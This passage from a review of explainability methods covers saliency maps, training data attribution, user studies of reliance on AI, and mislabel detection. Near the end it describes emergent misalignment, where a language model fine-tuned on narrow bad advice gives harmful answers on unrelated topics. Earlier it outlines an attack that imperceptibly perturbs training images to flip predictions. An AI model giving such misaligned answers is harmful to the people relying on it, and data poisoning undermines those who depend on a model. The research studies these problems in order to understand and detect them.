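Both kinds of explanation compare what happened with an imagined alternative, and their scores depend on which alternative is used. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often an entirely black one. Each pixel's score includes its difference from the baseline as a multiplier, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it. With training data, the alternative depends on whether retraining starts from scratch and which random choices stay the same.

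Removing one item at a time also fails in the same way for features and training examples. If a model can recognise a dog by either ear, covering one ear changes nothing, just as removing one of two identical photographs changed nothing in the nearest-neighbour example. The Shapley value, which SHAP and Data Shapley both estimate, was designed for such cases. It adds the items one by one in every possible order and averages the change each item makes. Suppose either copy of the photograph is enough for the answer "fish". A copy makes a difference of 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets a value of 0.5, where leave-one-out gave both zero. But a hundred training examples have about 10³⁰ subsets, and each subset would need its own model, so Covert and Lee call the exact calculation intractable even for a dataset of that size. In practice, researchers sample some of the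 orders.

Both feature attributions and data attributions also vary with the method used. Zhang and colleagues describe eight common feature attribution methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, as ways of approximating the model near the input with a simpler one. The methods define "near" and measure error differently, which helps explain why their maps can conflict. Data attribution methods conflict for a similar reason, because each family defines relevance differently.

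The most serious shared weakness is that a bad explanation can look good. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, earlier work found that some saliency maps hardly change when researchers randomise the model's parameters or shuffle the training labels. If a map neatly outlines a bird, a viewer will probably assume that the model relied on the bird, but an edge detector could draw a similar outline without using the model at all. Hanawa and colleagues borrowed the randomisation test from this research to evaluate explanations that present similar examples. Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the model in some way, but not that it would help anyone find a fault.

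### A tag, a stripe and a blur

One fault people hope to find is reliance on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. One network for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner. Published demonstrations often show an explanation exposing such a signal, but the researchers usually knew or suspected what it was. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also work for someone who doesn't know what the signal is.

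They planted signals in three sets of images: X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signals were a small hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a striped pattern, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays this was the pre-puberty group, so a network could learn to predict "pre-puberty" whenever it detected the signal.

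To confirm that a network had learned this, Adebayo and colleagues took images that it had assigned to other classes and added the signal:

*spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the signal's class*

They counted a network as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and we call such a network defective. They counted a network as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This check is a strength of the experiment because it establishes what the right explanation is before anyone tests a method.

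They then measured whether the explanation points to the signal when the image contains it. They also measured whether a defective network's explanations look different from a sound network's on images without the signal, which are all that an unsuspecting user would have. Finally, they measured whether a sound network's explanation wrongly suggests that the network relies on a signal that is in the image but that the network does not use.

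For saliency maps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the hand X-ray results for two of the four methods. One is the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and the other is guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

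| Maps compared | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network's map and an ideal map of the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Defective and sound networks' maps, images without the signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Defective and sound networks' maps, images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

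The maps highlighted the tag fairly well and mostly missed the blur, but they also highlighted the tag for sound networks. The sound network's gradient map matched the ideal map of the tag at 0.56, not far below the defective network's 0.65. For the dog photographs, the sound network's map matched slightly better than the defective network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag.

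The second row is harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the maps give no warning when the signal is unknown, but a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ on ordinary images. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a user normally has only one of the two networks, and an unusual map for an ordinary X-ray doesn't suggest a hospital tag.

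They also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's prediction of a class depends on a concept, which the user supplies as a set of example images, such as X-rays with tags. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the bones of the hand and wrist, the scores did not reveal that the network relied on something else.

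### Why same-class examples can mislead

Adebayo and colleagues ranked training examples using influence functions computed on a logistic regression instead of the network itself. They trained the regression on features from all the network's layers to imitate the network's outputs, and the two sets of outputs had a correlation of 0.87. The lists therefore explain the regression's predictions, though they were similar to the lists from representer points and TracIn, with average rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76.

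The lists did reveal the signal when the test image contained it. For all three signals, including the blur, more of the top training images had the signal if the network was defective. A person who suspects the hospital tag can therefore check whether the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray also have tags, but they have to choose a tagged X-ray to begin with.

For ordinary test images, Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the test image's class, and found no significant difference between defective and sound networks. This measure is rather crude because it uses only labels. A list full of tagged X-rays and a list without any could get the same score, even though a person might spot the tags at once.

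The same measure shows how a list can create false confidence. In the defective network, the share of same-class examples went up. The planted tag appears only in pre-puberty X-rays, so a network that groups images by the tag also groups them perfectly by class. A sound network has to compare bones, which look similar in neighbouring age groups, so its list may include a few hands from the wrong group. Suppose that, for a pre-puberty hand, the sound network's top ten contains seven pre-puberty hands and the defective network's contains ten. The second list would look like better evidence that the network has learned what hands of that age look like, even though that network relies on the tag.

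Adebayo and colleagues call this "illusory confidence" and saw the same rise with the knee X-rays. It also limits the use of Hanawa and colleagues' identical-class test, because a good score may be a reason to choose a method for producing lists but is not evidence that the model being explained is sound. Gradient cosine could hide the difference altogether, because it favours examples with the predicted label.

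### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of two randomly chosen groups knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw influential training examples, SmoothGrad maps (gradient maps averaged over many slightly noisy copies of an image), TCAV scores or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

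| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, not warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With influential examples, the median was 3 in all four conditions. Among people who had received no warning, this was one point below the control for both the defective model and the sound one. The lists seem to have made people more doubtful in general without helping them tell a good model from a bad one.

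SmoothGrad and TCAV did separate the two models by one point, but Adebayo and colleagues do not count a median of 3 as rejecting a model. By their standard, people rejected the defective model only when they were given TCAV and a warning, which produced a median of 2. People given influential examples or SmoothGrad maps did not reject it, even with the warning.

Single-point differences in the table may partly reflect noise, because the medians are coarse and, unexpectedly, people in the control condition who had received the warning were more willing to recommend the defective model than the sound one. The participants judged dog breeds, and a quarter of them had no familiarity with machine learning, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better. Still, the results give no evidence that a list of influential examples would alert an unsuspecting user.

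*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar result for feature attributions. The maps clearly emphasised a spurious background behind dogs and birds, but participants were unsure whether the model was reliable and did not reject it outright. Seeing the background highlighted evidently isn't enough if the viewer doesn't know what that implies about the model. Whether explanations help people with individual decisions is a separate question.

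### Scoring the parts of a training example

A list shows which training examples mattered, and a saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered. The obvious way to combine them is to make a saliency map of a training example. In the model with two features, this map would fill in the cells of a table whose totals we already know.

| Training example | First feature | Second feature | Total |
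|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), answer 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| (1, −2), answer −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The column totals are the feature attribution and the row totals are the credit for each training example. The cells show something that neither set of totals does. The second example supported the prediction overall, but its first feature worked slightly against it. (The columns match the ordinary feature attribution here because the products of the two features cancel out over the training data: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. In general, the parts of a training example need not line up so neatly with the parts of the test input.)

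For other models, we can ask how the test loss would change if part of a training input changed a little. Koh and Liang derived a formula for this in 2017. If the input of training example *i* shifts by a small amount δ, then:

*change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ (∂gᵢ/∂x) δ*

The new term, ∂*g*ᵢ/∂*x*, describes how the training example's gradient changes as each part of its input changes. The rest is the influence function, so the formula gives the rate at which the example's influence changes as we alter each pixel. An image with 50,000 pixel values gets 50,000 scores, which form a heat map over the training image.

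We can check this on the line fitted to four points. For the test example (2, 2), the formula predicts that moving the outlier from (4, 0) to (4.1, 0) will raise the test loss by 0.027. When we move the outlier and refit the line, the loss rises by 0.026.

Koh and Liang noted in one sentence that the formula could identify the features responsible for a prediction, but they mainly used it for an attack. They changed training images in the direction that raises the test loss fastest. People could not see the changes, but they flipped the model's predictions on test images. The attack is also a reason to read the heat maps with caution, because the pixels with the largest scores are those where a small change would have the most effect, and these may not be the pixels a person would call the content of the picture.

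### Ratings in film reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed the combination for text and called it training-feature attribution. They looked for a known shortcut in a classifier that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Some reviews include a rating such as "8/10", and a model can rely on that rating instead of the rest of the review. To confirm that the model used this shortcut, they edited the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating flipped the model's prediction for 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with the opposite extreme flipped the prediction for 38%.

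They then checked how often each method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. Ordinary feature attribution on the test review returned such a number for 64% of reviews with plain gradients and 78% with Integrated Gradients. Relative influence combined with gradients returned one for 98%. This combined method took the training reviews with the highest and lowest relative influence scores, found the most important word in each, and counted which words came up most often. Relative influence without word scores found no ratings, but this comparison is unfair to it, since treating every word in a long review as equally important will mostly return common words.

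The results ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on the choice of methods. The top result came from ranking training reviews by similarity instead of estimated influence, so the success came more from collecting words from many related reviews than from measuring influence accurately. The researchers had also chosen test reviews that all contained a rating. They describe finding suitable test cases as the biggest challenge in using these methods, which fits what Adebayo and colleagues found with images.

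### From words to pixels

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) extends the idea to images. It scores a training image by gradient cosine, then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the image's pixels to produce a saliency map. Because such maps are noisy, the method averages the maps from about 50 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

The resulting map depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlights the person if the test image shows a person, and the dog if it shows a dog. The maps can also help explain errors. One network mistook a sheep for a dog, and the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a photograph of a dog with a sheep. In the second, the map highlighted the dog. With the list alone, a reader might have wondered why a picture containing a sheep would count against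 "sheep".

To test whether the maps mark pixels that matter, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each made up of a test image and an influential image. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the influential image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. With the top 20% of pixels, the test loss fell by 0.078 on average. With a random 20%, it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

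This is good evidence that the highlighted pixels carry most of what the network would learn from the image in one more training step. It is less direct evidence about where the network's existing knowledge came from, because the influential images came from held-out data, which the network had never trained on.

Yolcu et al. (2025), in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, combine the two kinds of explanation in another way. Their method uses the theory of support vector machines, in which a prediction is a weighted sum over training examples and many of the weights are exactly zero. Most methods give almost every training example some small score, so a list of ten omits many examples that have some influence. With this method, the full list can be much shorter. Each remaining term compares the features of one training image with those of the test image, so the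 method can trace it back to the pixels that produced the match. Yolcu et al. report that data attribution with their method is up to 4.1 million times as fast as the original influence functions, and up to 11,000 times as fast as the most efficient approximation of them. They tested the accuracy of the data attribution with numerical measures, but checked the pixel-level explanations only by examining individual cases.

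Concept Influence, the method from Kowal and colleagues, connects the two fields in a different way. It uses concept directions much like TCAV's and, like TCAV, depends on a concept chosen in advance.

### A red square in the corner

The clearest demonstration of the combined approach uses a shortcut that appears only in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned that a red square means "sheep", and often classified sheep without one as cows.

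They first applied Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, to a misclassified image of a sheep, and it highlighted the sheep. A person looking at this map would see that the network focused on the right animal, but not why it misclassified the image. Grad-CAM could not have highlighted the square, because the test image didn't have one.

The training images with the highest gradient cosine were sheep with red squares. This alone proves little, because the researchers had added the square to the training images of sheep, so any list of those images would have shown it. The map of the top training image is more informative because it highlighted the red square much more than the sheep, which suggests that the network relied mostly on the square to identify sheep.

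That is one map, so they also ran a numerical test on three classes from CIFAR-10 (dogs, ships and cars). They added a coloured square to a share of the dog images and trained a new network for each of 17 shares, from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks more often mistook ships with the square for dogs. For five such ships per network, the researchers then mapped the ten most harmful training images and kept the top 10% of pixels in each map. The proportion of these pixels that fell inside the square also rose with the share of dogs that had it. The maps therefore tracked how much the networks relied on the shortcut, which is stronger evidence than a single map. A method that highlighted any bright square would not have produced the same rise among images that all contained one.

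In the numerical test, however, the researchers themselves added the square to the ships, so the test covers the case in which the user already knows the signal. The evidence for an unknown signal is still the sheep example, whose red square is easy to see. Neither experiment tested a signal like the blurred background, which leaves no bright patch for a map to mark. Showing that the maps do better than the lists that Adebayo and colleagues tested would also require a user study with people who did not know about the square.

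## Do people decide better when shown training examples?

A person working with an AI system has to decide whether to follow each prediction. Ideally, they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Showing people training examples could help if the examples gave them more reason to doubt wrong predictions than right ones.

Most studies of this question show people nearest neighbours instead of influence-ranked examples, and few show opponents, so their results only partly apply to lists of helpful and harmful examples. People probably compare cases in much the same way however the cases were chosen. But an influential example, unlike a nearest neighbour, may not resemble the case being decided. Poché and colleagues note that influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones, and that user studies are needed to find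 out whether people can use them.

### Studies of influence-ranked lists

Few user studies have shown people influence-ranked lists, and those few mostly measured opinions. *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking* found that seeing the influence of training examples significantly raised people's trust in a prediction, but only when the examples had high influence and the model performed well. In that condition, people could justify their decisions with examples more similar to the case in question. Trusting a good model more is reasonable, but people who do so can still follow its mistakes.

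*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does show opponents. It sorts influential training examples into four lists, by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label or another one. In one case, a classifier mistook a fish for a dog. People appeared in all the supporting pictures of dogs and also in the opposing pictures of fish, which suggested that the classifier treated a person as a sign of a dog. The opponents were useful here because they also showed people but were labelled as fish.

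To build its lists, AIDE first keeps the training examples with unusually large influence, then chooses among them by influence, similarity to the test example and variety. In the reported settings, similarity has four times the weight of influence.

Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate the explanations. Depending on the volunteers' experience and the kind of prediction, 80% to 100% agreed that the ordinary proponents helped them understand the prediction, compared with 60% to 81% for the other three lists. All 33 said that the contrast between lists improved their understanding. But the volunteers made no decisions that could be right or wrong and saw no other method's explanations, so their ratings don't show that four lists are better than one.

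The 200-participant study of dog-breed classifiers comes closest to testing how people decide when shown influential examples. The examples did not lead participants to reject a defective model. The evidence on decisions about individual cases comes from studies of nearest neighbours rather than influential examples.

### Two neighbours and their true labels

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions with an AI system. Half judged from a census profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

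Each participant practised on five cases, then judged 16 cases alone. They later judged the same 16 in a new order, with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight of the cases, the explanation was feature weights computed with LIME. For the other eight, it was the two nearest neighbours in the training data, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it. Copying the neighbours' labels would have been only 63% accurate on incomes and 60% on biographies, so people had to think about the examples to benefit from them.

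The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5%. Its usual accuracy was higher, at 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for biographies, but Chen and colleagues included extra errors to study how people responded to them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone, on these cases | People with AI and feature weights | People with AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biography | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

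With examples, people made better decisions than they or the AI did alone. Their improvement over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and marginal for incomes (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

Their counts also show where the improvement came from. The next table adds up the correct decisions over both tasks.

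| Cases | Alone, before feature weights | With feature weights | Alone, before examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (130 decisions) | 95 | 114 | 88 | 114 |
| AI wrong (78 decisions) | 31 | 16 | 38 | 34 |

When the AI was right, people made 114 correct decisions whichever explanation they saw. The advantage of examples came entirely from the cases in which the AI was wrong. Some of that advantage may be luck, because people working alone had already done better on the cases later shown with examples (38 correct decisions) than on those later shown with feature weights (31). Still, when the AI was wrong, feature weights roughly halved the number of correct decisions, while examples reduced it only slightly. People shown examples improved on their own decisions only when the AI was right.

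### How the examples warned people

The strongest warning that the AI might be wrong was seeing that it had been wrong about both neighbours. This happened in 23 decisions, and the AI was wrong about the case itself in all of them. People got 20 of the 23 right, up from 15 when they had worked alone. Some rejected both the AI's answer and their own first answer.

In 33 other decisions, the AI was wrong about the case but right about both neighbours. People got only 9 of these right, down from 13 when they decided alone. In the remaining 22 decisions where the AI was wrong about the case, it was right about one neighbour and wrong about the other, and correct decisions fell from 10 to 5. So the examples helped when they exposed the AI's errors, but may otherwise have given people false reassurance.

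An explanation can give this warning only if it shows both the AI's prediction and the true label for each example. Lists of proponents and opponents often show only the label. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training images before displaying their ImageNet lists, which would also have removed every warning of this kind. A network that fits its training data perfectly would give no warnings either. Labelled examples that the model never trained on could provide them, but could not explain where the prediction came from.

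What participants said while thinking aloud suggests two further reasons why examples worked better than feature weights. Examples sometimes taught people what to look for. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned the same kind of art venues as the two neighbouring examples, both biographies of professors, and correctly rejected the AI's answer of "teacher". Examples also interfered less with people's own judgement. Feature weights were shown by colouring words in the biography, and some participants scanned the colours instead of reading the text. Others rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature.

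Chen and colleagues suggest that examples may especially help people who know little about the subject. The five participants who scored lowest on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, so this is weak evidence.

The results also depend on how often the AI was wrong in the study. With examples, people predicting incomes were right 91% of the time when the AI was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong. If these rates held at the AI's usual accuracy of 80.8%, people would be right about 81% of the time, no better than the AI alone. The same calculation for biographies gives 76%, against 75.4% for the AI. People might behave differently with a more accurate system, but the study doesn't show that examples would help them outperform one.

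### When good examples mislead

In an experiment by Wang and Yin, by contrast, feature-based explanations did more than examples to help people rely on the model appropriately. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, one from the predicted class and one from a different class, so participants could not see the model fail on a similar case. The examples may also have been less similar to the case being judged, which would have made them harder to use.

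A larger experiment shows how examples can mislead. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on seven of the 12. Participants saw either no explanation, a heat map, the two training images closest to the photograph by the network's features, or those two images with heat maps drawn on them. Everyone also had a reference picture of each species.

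Casolin and colleagues measured reliance by how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and by how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A person who relies on the AI appropriately scores high on both measures.

| Explanation | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Final accuracy | Gain over first answers, in points |
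|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% | 7.2 |
| Heat map | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 4.1 |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% | 7.3 |
| Examples with heat maps | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% | 5.5 |

People who saw examples followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The two groups with examples, combined, switched to right answers significantly more often than the group with heat maps alone. They also gave up their own right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so examples did not improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

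The examples could mislead people because, in nearly every trial, both images showed the species the AI had named. When the AI was wrong, people therefore saw two pictures of the wrong species, chosen because they looked like the bird in question. Such pictures can create the same false confidence as the lists for the tagged X-rays.

In a second part of the experiment, people tried to guess the AI's answer from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both examples matched its answer, people who saw examples guessed correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw heat maps. However, the examples did not help people tell whether the AI's answer was right.

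Casolin and colleagues left out the labels and the AI's predictions for the examples, because heat maps contain no such information. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose participants benefited most when the examples exposed the AI's errors. But neither study compared examples with and without this information. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and only one asked people to think aloud, so the missing labels are a likely but unproven explanation.

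Other studies have mixed results. Casolin and colleagues cite an image classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people spot wrong advice, but feature-based explanations had no significant effect. They also cite Morrison and colleagues, who found that people who knew a lot about birds were more easily misled when good examples accompanied a wrong answer.

In a 2022 clinical comparison, also cited by Casolin and colleagues, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted the system's recommendations when shown examples rather than feature-based explanations. This does not establish that the two work equally well, because people could accept as many recommendations with one as with the other but accept more wrong ones.

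### Preferences, time and recent evidence

People don't reliably prefer the explanation that helps them most. In Chen and colleagues' study, seven of the 11 participants who preferred feature weights had performed better with examples. Feature weights were quicker to take in, and some people liked having their attention directed.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compares explanations based on examples with explanations based on general rules. People who saw an explanation with the AI's recommendation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation. When asked, 63% said they preferred the rules. A product team that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore drop examples without checking whether they helped people decide.

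Explanations also take time to read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Chen and colleagues' participants had to talk through each case, which may have made them study the examples more closely than they would at work. The benefit could be smaller for people who have many cases to get through and no one to talk them through with.

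*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a recent review of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, is also discouraging. It lists both example-based and feature-based explanations among the interventions that had no effect. Interventions that make people think harder about the AI's advice did better. But the finding on example-based explanations rests on three studies, and the review does not separate them by what the examples showed. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so the review provides little evidence about doctors or loan officers working in their own field.

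Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried using language models as participants. They adapted five earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', for 14 models, and checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results. They argue that a model's scores can differ from people's and still give the right order if the difference is similar for each kind of explanation.

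The models' rankings tended to agree with the human ones, but not reliably on every task. In one study, healthcare workers used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Agreement with the human ranking was clearly above zero for only five of the 14 models.

Even close agreement between the model's ranking and the human one would not confirm that examples help people, because Kenny and colleagues treat the original human ranking as correct. If Chen and colleagues' result was partly due to chance, a model could match it without showing which explanations actually help. Three conditions can also be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time. Language models may help researchers choose which explanations to test, but researchers still need to study radiologists to find out whether examples help them.

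### What practitioners want

In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning about what they would want from training examples. The interviewees worked in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and autonomous driving. None of them knew of training data attribution, but they liked the idea.

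People who used AI systems, unlike those who built them, mostly wanted to know when to trust a system. A doctor who had seen heat maps on chest images complained that they did not explain why the system had chosen one diagnosis over another that could affect the same part of the lungs. The doctor was interested in seeing similar cases, but had little time to look at any explanation and called a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic". An explanation that takes several minutes to read would be of little use to this doctor, even if it improved accuracy in an experiment.

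Developers were more interested in finding problems in the data, such as wrong labels, missing values and outdated records. One developer doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted to see relevant data as a collection. Another noted that training the same model on the same data several times can give different results.

After these interviews, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues surveyed 31 model developers in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024). The developers imagined working on a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model that had each made an error. They explored the training examples related to each error and could choose to see between one and ten. They also chose whether the tool measured an example's relevance by removing it, changing its label or giving it more weight.

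The developers chose ten examples about 64% of the time, and no one chose one or two. Ten was the maximum, so some may have wanted more. The developers said a group gave them a better overview of the error and made it easier to check their own theory about its cause. They also wanted the group to be small enough to manage.

Developers had no clear favourite among the three measures of relevance, choosing removal 38% of the time, extra weight 39% and a changed label 23%. Their preference depended on what they thought had gone wrong. They may want to know the effect of removing examples if they suspect bad data, or of adding more like them if they suspect a gap in the data.

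No developer chose the standard leave-one-out question about a single example. Leave-one-out effects can still be useful, since a tool can calculate individual scores and then form a group. But the members' scores may not add up to the group's effect, as the duplicate photographs showed, so a tool that displays ten examples should also estimate their combined effect.

Developers also wanted reliable explanations. They worried about whether the scores were accurate and whether changing the data to correct one error would alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. These are stated preferences from a small sample working with a mock-up, so they are better evidence of what developers would try first than of what would help them.

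### Fairness and privacy

When the examples are people's records, users may compare those people with each other. Some participants in Chen and colleagues' study suspected bias and discounted a prediction when the AI had given different answers for two examples of different genders. A high feature weight on gender could raise the same suspicion, but seeing two examples with different answers makes the difference in treatment more concrete.

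A suspicion of unfairness may be justified, but two examples are poor evidence for it. Suppose a lender's system refuses a woman and shows her a man with a similar income whom it accepted. The man may have had less debt, or the system may treat women worse in general. To find out, someone could change only the gender in her application and see whether the decision changes, or compare outcomes across many applicants. Conversely, if both examples shown are of people who were refused, the applicant may feel that the system treated similar people alike, even if it treated all three unfairly.

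An applicant may also object to the form of the explanation. "People similar to you did not repay" describes what other people did, which the applicant cannot change. An accurate explanation of the model's answer could therefore still fail to justify the decision to the applicant.

Showing training examples can also reveal private information about the people in them. In the income task, each example gave a person's age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, working hours, sex and race, along with whether they earned more than $50,000. Even without a name, someone who recognised the person from these details would learn something about their income. Removing names does little to hide the identity of people in some biographies. One biography in the study had the name blanked out but still included the person's position as vice president of a particular medical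 society.

Influence-ranked lists could make this problem worse, because the outliers that top many of them are easier to recognise and the system would show their records to many different users.

A company can reduce the risk by showing real records only to staff who already have access to them, or by replacing them with invented cases. Invented cases protect the people in the data, but the model did not learn from them, so they cannot show where a prediction came from. Hiding sensitive fields can also remove useful information. In the income task, the true label was the most private item on the screen, but without it people could not have seen that the AI had been wrong about both neighbours.

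## When does acting on the list fix the model?

Unlike a doctor or a loan applicant, a developer who finds a suspicious training example can correct its label, delete or rewrite it, or collect more data like it. The developer can then retrain the model and measure whether it is better.

### A shortage of children

Koh and Liang tried this kind of debugging on their hospital model, a logistic regression that used 127 features of each diabetic patient to predict whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The model made errors on children because 20 children's records were missing from its training data.

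A developer would normally check the model's weights first, but these did not clearly show the problem, since fourteen other features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. The influence scores for a misclassified child showed it much more clearly, because the four children left in the training data had by far the most influence. The formula for changing part of a training input also showed that the "child" feature contributed a lot to their influence.

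This shows the developer where to look, but not what to do. The right repair is to find more children's records, which the developer can work out only by asking why so few records have so much influence. Three of the four children's records count as harmful, but deleting them would leave the model to learn about all children from a single case.

### Self-influence and wrong labels

Wrong labels are easier to repair. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and simulated a person who checks the emails in some order and corrects the errors. The simulated person repaired the data faster by starting with the emails that had the highest self-influence than by starting with those that had the highest training loss or by checking at random. The result held over 40 repeats with different flipped labels.

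Self-influence, an example's influence on itself, uses the same gradient on both sides of the influence formula:

*self-influence of example i ≈ (1/n) gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ*

Self-influence estimates how much the model's loss on a training example would rise if the model had not trained on that example. A correctly labelled spam email usually resembles other spam, so the model would classify it correctly even without training on it. If an email has the wrong label, little else in the data supports that label, so the model fits it only to the extent that it learned from that one email.

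The line fitted to four points shows how self-influence differs from training loss.

| Training example | Training loss | Self-influence | Real rise in its own loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.142 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| (2, 2) | 0.569 | 0.152 | 0.189 |
| (3, 3) | 1.280 | 0.768 | 1.332 |
| (4, 0) | 1.742 | 1.858 | 6.258 |

The outlier's training loss is only slightly higher than that of (3, 3), but its self-influence is more than twice as large, because self-influence also reflects how far a point can pull the line towards itself. Although the estimate for the outlier is much too low, someone deciding which point to check first needs only the order of the scores.

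TracIn's version of self-influence multiplies the squared length of an example's gradient by the learning rate at each checkpoint and adds up the results. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10 in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent*, the first version of the TracIn paper. They mislabelled 10% of the training images, giving each the wrong label that a network trained on clean data scored highest. Training on the altered data lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%, but the network fitted 99.6% of the training labels, so it must have memorised nearly all the wrong ones.

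The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. TracIn probably did better because it used checkpoints saved before the network had memorised the errors. Correcting the labels TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

A person who checked the first 10,000 of the 50,000 images would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, along with up to 6,000 images whose labels are correct. The list is good for someone who will look at each image, but deleting all 10,000 would remove thousands of correctly labeled images, many of them probably rare or difficult cases that the model needs.

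### Which bad advice does the most damage?

The problem is harder for language models, because the unwanted behaviour may not look like any of the training examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as wrong advice about cars, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether some bad examples contribute more to this effect than others.

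Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, then asked it 44 questions ten times each. Another model rated how well each answer fitted human values on a scale from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

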